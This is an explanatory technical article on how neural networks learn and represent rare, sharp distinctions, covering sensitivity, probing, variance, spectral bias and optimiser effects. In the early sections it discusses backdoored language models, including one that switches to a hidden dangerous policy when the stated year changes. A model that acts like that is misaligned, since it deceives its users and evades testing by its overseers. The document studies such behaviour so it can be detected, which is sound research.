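# How well neural networks represent rare and sharp distinctions in behaviour

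## What it means for a network to represent a rare or sharp distinction

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. It has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training automatically adjusts them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Broad regularities determine the right output for most inputs, but for some it depends on a much narrower detail, such as an obscure date, a single digit or an unusual phrase. Researchers have asked whether trained networks learn these narrow distinctions, what form the distinctions take inside the network, and whether inspection could reveal them. These questions matter in AI safety because a dangerous behaviour may appear on so few inputs that ordinary testing never includes one.

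Most networks compute in layers. A layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of parameters, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function to each result, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The numbers a network computes internally for a given input are its activations. At each layer they form a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, this space has 768 dimensions. Most current language models are transformers, which also move information between positions in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, describes how each component of a transformer adds its result to a running total that later layers take as input.

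A network is trained to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it is doing, averaged over examples. For a classifier, the loss on each example is typically the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it, and repeats this many thousands of times. Because the loss is an average, an error confined to one input in ten thousand barely changes it.

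### Rare is not the same as sharp

A distinction is rare if it affects the output on only a small fraction of inputs. It is sharp if a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. Rarity depends on how often different inputs occur and sharpness depends on the function, and either can occur without the other.

A distinction can be rare without being sharp. Hardly any text mentions the birthplace of a minor medieval bishop, but rewording the question or misspelling a word in it should not change the answer. Parity is sharp but not rare. The parity of a string of bits (0s and 1s) is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. It matters on every input, and flipping any one bit reverses it.

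A backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that a particular input pattern (the trigger) switches on, can be both rare and sharp. One example in the survey by Barez and colleagues is a language model that behaves normally when the context gives the year as 2023 and follows a hidden dangerous policy when the year is 2024, a difference of one digit. Such a trigger can be common in training but rare in use. Whoever plants it can put it in half of the training examples, while users might almost never type it. Its frequency in training affects whether the network learns the behaviour, while the chance that anybody notices depends partly on how often the trigger comes up in use.

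### Two measures of sharpness

For functions of bits, the standard measure is sensitivity. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, define the sensitivity of a function $f$ at an input $x$, written $s_x(f)$, as the number of positions at which flipping the bit changes $f(x)$. Average sensitivity is the mean of this count over all $2^n$ inputs of length $n$:

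$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x} s_x(f)$$

Three bits are few enough to do the whole calculation by hand. The table compares parity, majority (whether there are more 1s than 0s) and a miniature trigger that fires only on the input 111.

| Number of 1s in the input | Inputs of this kind | Sensitivity of parity | Sensitivity of majority | Sensitivity of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
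| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Average over 8 inputs | | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The gaps in average sensitivity widen quickly as inputs get longer. Parity of $n$ bits has average sensitivity $n$, the maximum possible. The average sensitivity of majority grows only like the square root of $n$ because, as Kozachinskiy and colleagues note, almost all inputs are far from a tie and have sensitivity zero. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) gives an average sensitivity of $k$ for a parity that involves only $k$ of the $n$ bits.

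The trigger, by contrast, has a low average sensitivity. Its sensitivity is $n$ at the all-ones input, 1 at each of that input's $n$ neighbours and 0 everywhere else, so the average is $2n/2^n$. For a 20-bit trigger this is about 0.00004, even though flipping any bit of the all-ones input changes the output. A function can therefore have a low average sensitivity and still be extremely sharp in one small place.

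Images and activations are not strings of bits, and for continuous inputs a different measure is needed. Teney, Jiang and colleagues, in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, use total variation. They draw a straight line between two training inputs, evaluate the network at evenly spaced points along it, and add up the absolute changes from each point to the next:

$$\mathrm{TV} \approx |f(x_2)-f(x_1)| + |f(x_3)-f(x_2)| + \dots$$

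They then average over many such lines. If the network's outputs at five points are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, the total variation is 4, whereas outputs that climb steadily through 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have a total variation of 1.

Total variation adds up all the rises and falls in the output, so it is the same for an abrupt step and a gentle slope of equal height. For example, the sequence 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, as does a gradual rise from 0 to 1. Telling them apart also requires the size of the largest step. Because total variation is estimated from points sampled along lines, the estimate will miss rare behaviour if the output jumps only in a narrow region that none of the lines crosses or that falls between two sampled points.

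How sharply a network needs to distinguish between similar inputs depends on the task. Similar images usually have similar labels, but Teney and colleagues point out that in tables of records, a small change, such as a different day of the week, can abruptly change the right answer.

### Computed, encoded, used, found

The word "represent" can make claims of different strength. In *Use and usability*, Baker and colleagues (2026) sort its meanings in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels: a representation carries information, carries it in a usable format, or carries information that something downstream uses. Some writers accept only the strongest meaning. For example, Harding's 2023 criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require the system to use the information to perform its task. It is safer to split the matter into four questions.

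A network computes a distinction if its outputs depend correctly on it. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, call any task-relevant property of an input a feature, for example whether a sentence contains a given phrase. They count a network as computing a feature if it outputs its value correctly on inputs held back from training, which can be tested without access to the activations. For a rare distinction, overall accuracy is almost useless as evidence, because a network that ignores a distinction affecting one input in ten thousand can still be right 99.99% of the time. The test set has to contain enough of the rare cases to score them separately.

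**Do the activations encode it?** They do if one can read the distinction off them. The usual instrument is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on activations to predict a property. From an activation vector $h$ it computes

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy on new examples means that the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, since the encoding may be non-linear or the labelled examples too few. A more flexible classifier gets round the first problem and creates another: it may work out the property for itself from raw ingredients in the activations. As a control, Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a probe's accuracy with what the same kind of probe achieves on randomly assigned labels.

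If a network computes a yes-or-no feature at an output unit, the activations just before that unit must encode the feature linearly, because the unit is a linear readout. Earlier layers must also carry the information that determines the answer, but that information may be scattered or only partly processed, in a form that no linear probe can read.

A probe cannot show whether the network uses an encoding, because activations can contain information that no later layer uses. A causal intervention tests this by changing the encoding, leaving the rest alone as far as possible, and checking whether the output changes. One version removes the component of $h$ along the probe's direction $w$, replacing $h$ with $h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$. Another, activation patching, copies part of the activations from a run on one input into a run on a different input. A third adds a vector to the activations.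 Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two features at once, an easy one (the value of one input bit) and a hard one (the parity of four other bits), and measured the average difference in activations between inputs with and without each feature. Adding or subtracting a multiple of one feature's difference vector flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input and left its answer about the other feature unchanged, except at very large multiples.

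An intervention with no effect proves less than one that works, since the network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere.

Experiments have found activations that encode information without affecting a network's output, and others that affect the output although probes can read little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the activations at those positions, but patching them no longer affected the prediction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a related result from splitting activations into many learned components. Switching off the components that both the probe and the model relied on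 changed the model's output far more often than switching off an equal number that only the probe relied on.

**Does a given tool find it?** The answer depends on the tool as well as the network. Each method has its own data, budget and criterion for what to report, and all of these can cause it to miss a distinction that the network computes, encodes and uses. Variance is the worst criterion for finding rare distinctions.

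### Why a rare distinction looks small

Variance measures how widely the activations spread around their average over a set of inputs. The variance explained by a feature is the share of that spread that the feature's value accounts for. Lampinen and colleagues calculate it with a linear regression that predicts the activations from the feature, whereas a probe predicts the feature from the activations. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same encoding. A rare feature usually explains little of the variance, even when a probe can predict it accurately, because it has the same value on almost all inputs.

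Suppose a feature is present in a fraction $p$ of inputs and shifts the activations by a fixed vector $d$ whenever it is present. Write $z = 1$ when it is present and $z = 0$ when it is absent, so that its contribution to the activations is $zd$. The average contribution is $pd$. Inputs with the feature lie at a squared distance of $(1-p)^2\|d\|^2$ from that average, and inputs without it at $p^2\|d\|^2$. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the variance that the feature adds:

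$$p(1-p)^2\|d\|^2 + (1-p)p^2\|d\|^2 = p(1-p)\|d\|^2$$

If everything else in the activations varies independently of the feature, this amount simply adds to the rest.

For example, suppose the activations have 100 dimensions, $d$ has length 10, and everything else varies with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, for a total variance of 100.

| Fraction of inputs with the feature | $p(1-p)$ | Variance added | Share of total variance | Variance along $d$ (other directions: 1) |
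|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 | 20% | 26 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 9 | 8.3% | 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00009999 | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1.01 |

In all three rows the feature moves the activations by the same amount, ten standard deviations of the background along $d$. If the background follows a normal distribution, a linear readout with its threshold halfway would misclassify about one input in 3.5 million, whatever the value of $p$. Yet the feature's share of the variance falls by a factor of about 2,000 from the top row to the bottom. Principal component analysis, which ranks directions by variance, would put $d$ first in the upper two rows. In the bottom row, $d$ would be almost indistinguishable from the other 99 directions by this measure. For the rarest feature to add as much variance as the most common, its vector would have to be 50 times as long.

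A small variance therefore does not show a weak encoding. It may only show that the feature is seldom present.

The calculation holds $d$ fixed, but in a trained network it can differ between features. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that, in the network with the easy and the hard feature, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance just before the output and the hard one around 5%. Both features were present in half of the inputs, so rarity cannot explain the gap, and the difference vector for the easy feature must have been roughly three times as long. The network still computed both features without error on new inputs. Even a real difference in encoding, such as this difference in length, therefore need not show up in behaviour.

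Large language models give a further reason not to treat the variance along a direction as a measure of its importance. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) treats importance as the variance along a direction multiplied by how strongly the output responds to movement along it, so ranking directions by variance ignores the second factor. That omission is serious in GPT-2 small, where *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (Quemy, 2026) found that two directions carry 90% of the variance in the final layer but almost none of what the model needs to predict the next word. Quemy then pushed the activations by equal distances along different directions and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. Pushing along the eight directions of highest variance changed them by 0.12 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions), compared with 0.56 for eight random directions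 and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output.

Pythia-70m, another of the six models Quemy measured, has nothing like this extreme concentration of variance. But all six needed 70 to 90% of their dimensions to predict text nearly as well as they did with all of them. In GPT-2 small, where he broke this requirement down by token (a word or piece of a word), rare tokens accounted for most of it. When he compressed the final activations to fewer coordinates, eight were enough for the median token in the most frequent quarter, while the median token in the rarest quarter needed more than 128.

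## Why gradient descent fits smooth functions first

A network can compute a sharp distinction only if it trains long enough to fit one. Gradient descent tends to fit the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts, which is called spectral bias or the frequency principle. These names come from writing a function as a sum of waves, where a wave's frequency is the number of full cycles it makes across the range of inputs. A gentle slope consists mostly of low frequencies, while an abrupt jump also needs high ones.

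In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a network with six layers of 256 units to fit 200 evenly spaced points on a sum of ten waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the lowest frequencies first and the highest last. It kept this order even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one, although fitting the tallest wave first would have reduced the loss most. Shifting the trained parameters in random directions also degraded the high-frequency part of the output much more than the low-frequency part.

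### How the error splits into components

The standard explanation is a calculation about very wide networks. Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors on the training examples. Write $f(x_i)$ for the network's output on example $i$, $y_i$ for the correct output and $r_i = y_i - f(x_i)$ for the remaining error. Let $\nabla f(x_i)$ be the list of numbers that give the effect on $f(x_i)$ of a slight change in each parameter. If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters $\theta$ at the rate

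$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \eta \sum_j r_j \nabla f(x_j)$$

Every example contributes to this movement, and the movement changes the output on every example. By the chain rule, the errors change at the rate

$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -\eta \sum_j H_{ij}\, r_j, \qquad H_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j)$$

The number $H_{ij}$ measures how much a correction on example $j$ also shifts the output on example $i$. The neural tangent kernel is the function that gives this number for any two inputs.

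In an ordinary network $H$ changes as the parameters change. In a sufficiently wide network with suitable starting values, each parameter moves so little that $H$ stays almost constant. This is the kernel limit, and it makes the equation easy to solve. The matrix $H$ has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it stretches without turning, and the stretching factor for each is its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which is never negative. If $c_i$ is the component of the error along eigenvector $i$, then $c_i$ no longer depends on the other components:

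$$c_i(t) = c_i(0)\, e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

Two examples show why smooth components have the large eigenvalues. Suppose two inputs are so similar that $H_{11} = H_{22} = 1$ and $H_{12} = 0.9$. The eigenvalue is 1.9 for the error they share and 0.1 for the difference between their errors. Removing 95% of the shared error takes about $1.6/\eta$, whereas removing 95% of the difference takes about $30/\eta$. The network therefore takes 19 times as long to learn to tell the two inputs apart as it does to learn what they have in common.

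The same thing happens across a neighbourhood of similar inputs. Each correction also reduces the other errors if they all have the same sign, but the corrections mostly cancel if the signs alternate.

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this result for two-layer networks of large but finite width in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*. The error along each leading eigenvector shrinks at a rate set by its eigenvalue, up to a small remainder, whatever the target function. Components with larger eigenvalues also need fewer training examples and narrower networks, so a sharp component can require more data and width as well as more training time. In their experiments, networks with 4,096 hidden units learned smooth components before jagged ones even when the inputs were unevenly distributed, for example with three quarters of them on one half of a sphere.

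### The k-squared law and the cost of an edge

*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (Basri, Jacobs and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much more slowly networks learn high frequencies when the inputs are spread evenly around a circle. In that case $H_{ij}$ depends only on the angle between two inputs, and the eigenvectors are the sine and cosine waves. For a two-layer network of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the eigenvalue of a wave of frequency $k$ falls in proportion to $1/k^2$, so the time needed to learn the wave is proportional to $k^2$.

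They tested the law by training networks on one wave at a time until the error fell to 5% of its original value. The measured exponent was 1.94 for a two-layer network, 1.94 for one with five hidden layers and 2.11 for one with ten, although the theory covers only the two-layer network. The law is less reliable at predicting a particular run. When a network learned a sum of two waves, of frequencies 4 and 14, it fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 passes through the data and the whole function only after about 22,000. That is 440 times as long, whereas the law would give about 12 times, the square of 14/4.

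Suppose a target function on an interval of length 1 is 0 on the left and 1 on the right, and rises from 0 to 1 within a width of 0.01. Reproducing this edge requires frequencies up to about $1/0.01 = 100$. By the $k^2$ law, the highest-frequency wave takes $100^2 = 10{,}000$ times as long to learn as the lowest-frequency one. The same calculation gives the width of the edge in the network's output at each stage of training.

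| Training time (slowest wave = 1) | Highest frequency fitted | Approximate width of the edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The network learns most of the step early in training. The remaining error is in a strip around the edge, and the strip contains fewer inputs as it narrows.

The figure of 10,000 assumes a single input dimension, evenly spread inputs, squared error, plain gradient descent and the kernel limit, and it also depends on which parameters are trained. *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Hong, Siegel and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network in which only the output weights change, and finds eigenvalues that fall with the fourth power of frequency. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) likewise finds that $n$ steps resolve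 frequencies only up to about $n^{1/4}$. In that setup, the edge would take 100 million times as many steps to learn as the slowest wave. The eigenvalues fall faster there because changing the output weight of a ReLU unit adds a bend to the function, whereas changing the constant inside the unit adds a step, which contains much more high-frequency material.

High frequencies take even longer to learn when the input has more dimensions. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, Basri and colleagues measured training times that grew roughly as $k^3$ for frequency $k$, and they calculated that the growth is steeper in higher dimensions. High frequencies may be easier to learn on real data than this suggests, because real data often occupies only a thin, curved part of the input space. Rahaman and colleagues found that high frequencies become easier to learn when that part has a complicated shape.

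### Why one steep boundary is cheap for a classifier

The edge example overstates the difficulty for a classifier, which does not have to build the edge out of waves. A two-class classifier computes a score $s$ and converts it into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. If the score is the straight line $s = a(x - 0.5)$, the probability rises from 12% to 88% across a strip of width $4/a$. With $a = 4$ the transition is as wide as the whole interval, and multiplying the score by 100, so that $a = 400$, narrows it to 0.01.

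The predicted label is easier still, since it switches at exactly 0.5 for any positive $a$. Once the labels on both sides are right, the usual classification loss keeps falling as $a$ grows. Increasing $a$ takes training time too, and the inputs closest to the boundary are the last to get confident predictions.

Some rare and sharp distinctions also require only a linear score. For example, the miniature trigger that fires only on the input 111 can use the score $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2.5$, which is 0.5 on 111 and at most −0.5 on every other input. Multiplying the score by 20 raises the probability of firing above 99.99% on 111 and lowers it below 0.01% on every other input.

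Multiplying a score by a constant does not make it cross zero more often. If the labels alternate many times, the score must rise and fall as often, so it must contain high frequencies. Basri and colleagues trained networks on points on a circle whose labels alternated at frequency $k$, leaving out points near the boundaries. With a classification loss and ten hidden layers, training time grew roughly as $k^{2.34}$. The experiment varied the number of alternations, so it does not measure how long a single steep boundary takes to learn.

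A small region surrounded by the other class is also hard to fit. The smooth score $0.000025 - (x-0.5)^2$ is positive only on a strip of width 0.01, and its values there are so small that it needs a multiplier of 80,000 to reach 88% confidence at the centre. The single boundary needed a multiplier of only 400 to reach the same confidence at the same distance from the boundary. The alternative is a score with a narrow peak, which again requires high frequencies.

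### Sensitive functions in transformers

For functions of bits, parities take the place of waves. Any function of $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities, each over some subset $P$ of the bits, and the size of the subset corresponds to frequency. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use the identity

$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \sum_P \lambda_P^2\, |P|$$

where $\lambda_P$ is the weight of the parity over $P$ and the two possible outputs are written as −1 and 1. Average sensitivity is thus a kind of average frequency.

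Hahn and Rofin start from the fact that attention moves information between positions by taking a weighted average. In a long input of $n$ bits, a single bit therefore usually has only a small influence, of order $1/n$, on the result at other positions. To compute a function that depends on every bit, the network has to amplify these small influences. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides the activations at each position by their standard deviation, which magnifies small differences when the standard deviation is tiny. Hahn and Rofin proved that when average sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$, as it does for parity, either the parameters or this amplification must grow as inputs get longer.

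Such amplification is fragile. A slight change in the parameters moves the tiny standard deviation, and most of the sensitivity disappears. Let $D$ be the average squared change in the output after a small random shift in all the parameters. For sufficiently wide transformers and outputs of −1 or 1, the theorem gives, up to a small correction,

$$D \ge \frac{\mathrm{as}(f)}{n}$$

in the limit of long inputs, however small the shift. For parity the right-hand side is 1, which is the squared error of a network that answers 0 to everything. A transformer that computes parity on long inputs therefore sits at an isolated point in the space of parameters, where gradient descent is unlikely to find it. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments this fragility increased with input length for parity and hardly at all for less sensitive functions.

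The theorem gives almost no reason to expect a rare trigger to be hard for a transformer. The 20-bit trigger has a tiny average sensitivity, so the bound is only about 0.000002. On this account, the hard functions for transformers are those that are sensitive on a large share of their inputs. A function whose output changes only for one exact phrase is sensitive on very few.

The theorem also calls for caution because it concerns the limit of very long inputs and covers encoders, in which every position can draw on the whole input. In most language models that generate text, each position can draw only on earlier ones. The theorem also describes the shape of the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows that results about the limit can be misleading at practical lengths. It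 proves that for long enough inputs, a transformer with random parameters almost surely has some inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. This predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn to report the first bit of a string, since flipping that bit always changes the answer, but they do learn it at practical lengths.

### Architecture or optimiser?

Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Redshift* that much of the preference for smooth functions exists before gradient descent begins. They gave networks random parameters, evaluated them on a grid of inputs and measured the average frequency of the resulting functions. Almost all the ReLU networks produced simple, low-frequency functions, whatever their depth or the size of their parameters. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, the functions became much more complex as depth or parameter size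 increased. Layer normalisation and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) favoured simple functions, while multiplying activations together favoured complex ones.

The most telling case from Teney and colleagues is a network whose parameters directly set the strengths of different waves. With random parameters, it produces something like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but it generalises so badly that they call it practically useless. If gradient descent alone produced the preference for smooth functions, this network should have shown it too.

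Hong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by analysing training theoretically. They replaced ReLU with a hat-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. When the hats are suitably scaled, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues stays bounded as the network widens, so the network should learn all frequencies at similar speeds. In an experiment on a sum of three waves, ReLU and tanh networks learned the slow waves first, but the hat network did not.

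The two explanations can be reconciled. In the kernel limit, the architecture, starting parameters and data determine $H$ and its eigenvalues, and gradient descent learns each component at a rate set by its eigenvalue. Changing the activation function can therefore remove the bias even with the same optimiser, as it did for Hong and colleagues. An optimiser that divided each component's update by that component's eigenvalue would also remove the bias, even with the same architecture. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) attributes spectral bias to the interplay of architecture, initialisation and gradient dynamics.

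The evidence from random networks better explains which functions a network settles on than the order in which it learns them. *Neural Redshift* says that its results do not invalidate earlier work on gradient descent, and most of its experiments used small models. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that both gradient descent and architecture affect generalisation. They compared trained networks with random ones that happened to fit the same small training set perfectly. Extra width improved generalisation only in the trained networks, so they attributed the improvement to gradient descent. They attributed the effect of extra depth to the architecture, because it harmed generalisation about equally in both kinds of network.

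The effect of ReLU is still disputed. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) says that the kinks in ReLU units weaken spectral bias, whereas *Neural Redshift* reports that ReLU networks are the most reliably biased toward simple functions. Both could be right. A kink has more high-frequency components than a smooth curve, which helps a ReLU network learn fine detail, but ReLU networks don't become jagged when their parameters are large, as tanh networks do.

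### What newer theory changes

Kernel theory remains the dominant framework, according to *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026), and recent work has mostly changed what counts as smooth. *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that very deep networks favour the principal modes of the data, the patterns along which the inputs vary most. These are often, but not always, low frequencies. In its example, the inputs pass through a layer of waves centred on a frequency $\mu$, and the network learns frequencies near $\mu$ before lower ones.

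Language models first convert each token into a learned vector, and two texts that differ by one digit may have vectors that are far apart. A distinction that looks sharp in the text could therefore be broad in the vectors that later layers receive. In that case, neither the edge example nor the number of changed characters would predict how long the model takes to learn it.

The kernel limit also leaves out the substantial changes that ordinary networks make to their internal features during training. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, studied these changes in classifiers with one hidden layer. Units that happen to start close to a useful direction grow exponentially faster than the rest. As they reduce the loss, they also reduce the gradients, so the other units grow little. Pinson was explaining how networks come to use only part of their capacity, but the mechanism suggests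 that distinctions learned early can also slow the learning of later ones. In the kernel calculation, each is learned at its own independent rate.

Networks can still represent sharp functions, even though gradient descent learns them slowly. In the kernel calculation, any error component with a positive eigenvalue shrinks towards zero as training continues. After time $t$, the components still largely unlearned are those with eigenvalues well below $1/(\eta t)$. Components with an eigenvalue of exactly zero do not shrink. Basri and colleagues found some in two-layer networks without bias terms, which cannot represent odd frequencies of 3 or more, and restoring the bias terms removed the problem. Parity also has known transformer solutions, although they are hard to find by training. The theorems on spectral bias establish the order and speed of learning, so whether a trained network contains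 a particular sharp distinction depends on how long it trained and on what data.

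## Why rare cases are learned slowly, and what the optimiser changes

Rare distinctions are also slow to learn, in their case because the loss is an average, so a class with few examples has little influence on each update. The size of the effect depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent keeps the whole imbalance in its parameter changes, while Adam and Muon, two optimisers used to train language models, remove much of it.

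### How frequency enters the update

A classifier with $c$ classes gives each class $j$ a score $z_j$ and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_j = e^{z_j}/\sum_i e^{z_i}$. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct class. Differentiating the loss, $-\log p$, shows that gradient descent raises the correct class's score in proportion to $1-p$ and lowers each wrong class's score in proportion to its probability.

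Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, worked out the consequences for very simple data. All examples of a class are identical, and examples of different classes are perpendicular, so no parameter serves two classes. Suppose class $k$ supplies a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data and all scores start at zero. The wrong scores then stay equal to one another, and a single number $g$, the gap between the correct score and the wrong ones, describes the progress on that class. Averaging over the data multiplies the push by $\pi_k$, so with learning rate $\eta$

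$$\frac{dg}{dt} = \eta\,\pi_k\,(1-p)\,\frac{c}{c-1}, \qquad p = \frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+c-1}$$

Every class follows the same learning curve, at a speed proportional to its share of the data. A class that makes up 0.01% of the examples therefore takes 1,000 times as long to reach a given accuracy as one that makes up 10%.

Sign descent is a simpler optimiser that moves every parameter by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. Multiplying a gradient by a positive number does not change its sign, so the update does not depend on $\pi_k$. The correct score rises and the wrong scores fall at rate $\eta$, so the gap grows at rate $2\eta$ for every class. The table gives the time each method needs to reach a given probability of the right answer with 1,000 classes, in units of $1/\eta$.

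| Share of the data | Gradient descent, to 50% | Gradient descent, to 99% | Sign descent, to 50% | Sign descent, to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79 | 1,100 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 0.01% | 79,000 | 1,100,000 | 3.5 | 5.8 |

Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because in practice the two methods would use different learning rates.

Raising the learning rate does not stop gradient descent from learning rare classes slowly, because the most common class limits how high the rate can go. Kunstner and colleagues illustrate this with a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_k \pi_k w_k^2/2$, for which each step multiplies $w_k$ by $1-\eta\pi_k$. With $\eta = 10$, a component with $\pi_k = 0.1$ reaches zero in one step, while a component with $\pi_k = 0.0001$ keeps 99.9% of its value at each step and takes about 3,000 steps to shrink by 95%. Above $\eta = 20$, the common component overshoots zero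 by more at each step and grows without limit.

Adam is close to sign descent. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Without the averaging, the result would be the gradient divided by its absolute value, which is its sign.

### Infrequent words and barcoded digits

When a language model predicts the next token, each token in the vocabulary is a class. The frequency of the $k$th most common token is roughly proportional to $1/k$. Each rare token is negligible by itself, but together they make up a large part of the text. Slow progress on rare tokens therefore slows the fall in average loss, whereas slow progress on the rare class in a two-class problem with a 99:1 split would have little effect.

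Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and sorted the tokens by frequency into ten groups that each covered about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent made good progress on the frequent groups and little or none on the infrequent ones. After 15,000 steps, the loss on the rarest tenth was still higher than before training. Adam made progress on all ten. The same pattern appeared on text held back from training.

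Rare words might be harder to predict for reasons other than their frequency, so Kunstner and colleagues built an image task in which they controlled the frequency. They started from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with about 5,000 images in each of ten classes. They copied images, added a barcode (a 10-bit number drawn in a corner), and treated each combination of digit and barcode as a new class. This gave 10,240 extra classes with five images each, which made up half of the data. On the combined set, gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half, while Adam learned both halves. When they trained on the barcoded images alone, so that all classes were equally common, both optimisers reached negligible error within 200 steps.

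This control also helps separate rarity from sharpness. Flipping one bit of a barcode changes the correct class, yet gradient descent fitted the barcodes quickly when all classes were equally common. However, these are training losses, and with five images per class a network could reach a low loss by memorising.

The same gap appeared with photographs from ImageNet. On a subset with ten images per class, a convolutional network learned about equally well with either optimiser. On a subset of similar size with class frequencies proportional to $1/k$, gradient descent fell behind on the rare classes.

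The gap appeared even when every update used the whole dataset, so small random batches that happened to contain no rare examples did not cause it. Rescaling the whole gradient to a fixed length helped less than changing its direction, and sign descent performed about as well as Adam. Kunstner and colleagues also gave rare classes more weight in the loss. Weights of $1/\sqrt{\pi_k}$ improved gradient descent on all four problems they tested, but the full correction of $1/\pi_k$ did not always help.

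Imbalance alone does not make rare classes slower to learn. In a linear model whose inputs were almost all perpendicular to one another, gradient descent fitted rare and common classes at similar speeds, because each example had its own direction and a common class gained nothing from having more examples. When examples of a class resemble one another, the eigenvalue of their shared error grows with the number of examples, so gradient descent learns common classes first, just as it learns smooth components first in spectral bias.

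Gradient descent eventually learns rare classes. In a long run on a small linear problem, it reduced the loss on every class, although the loss on the rarest classes took more than 1,000 steps to fall below its starting value. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only reason Adam trains language models faster.

### What Muon does to a gradient matrix

Adam treats the parameters of a network as one long list. Muon works on whole weight matrices, which matters when many parameters store each fact jointly. Suppose a matrix must return an answer vector $u$ when given a question vector $v$ of length 1. Adding $uv^\top$ to the matrix stores this fact, because $(uv^\top)v = u$. The gradient is then roughly a sum of such terms, with larger multipliers for more frequent facts.

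Any matrix can be written as

$$G = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

where the $u_i$ are perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the same is true of the $v_i$, and the strengths $s_i$, called singular values, are positive. Muon replaces every $s_i$ with 1 and uses $\sum_i u_i v_i^\top$ as the update. In practice it starts from a running sum of recent gradients and approximates the result with about five rounds of matrix multiplication.

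Take a common fact with strength 0.1 and a rare one with strength 0.0001. Let the question and answer vectors both be $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ for the common fact and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ for the rare one. Their combined gradient, with the sign chosen so that adding it lowers the loss, is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.05005 & 0.04995 \\ 0.04995 & 0.05005 \end{pmatrix}$$

Gradient descent moves 1,000 times as far towards the common fact as towards the rare one. All four entries of the gradient are positive, so sign descent adds a matrix of ones, which is twice the common fact and contains none of the rare one. Sign descent therefore makes no progress on the rare fact until the gradient for the common fact is smaller than the gradient for the rare one. Muon adds the identity matrix, which contains both facts with strength 1.

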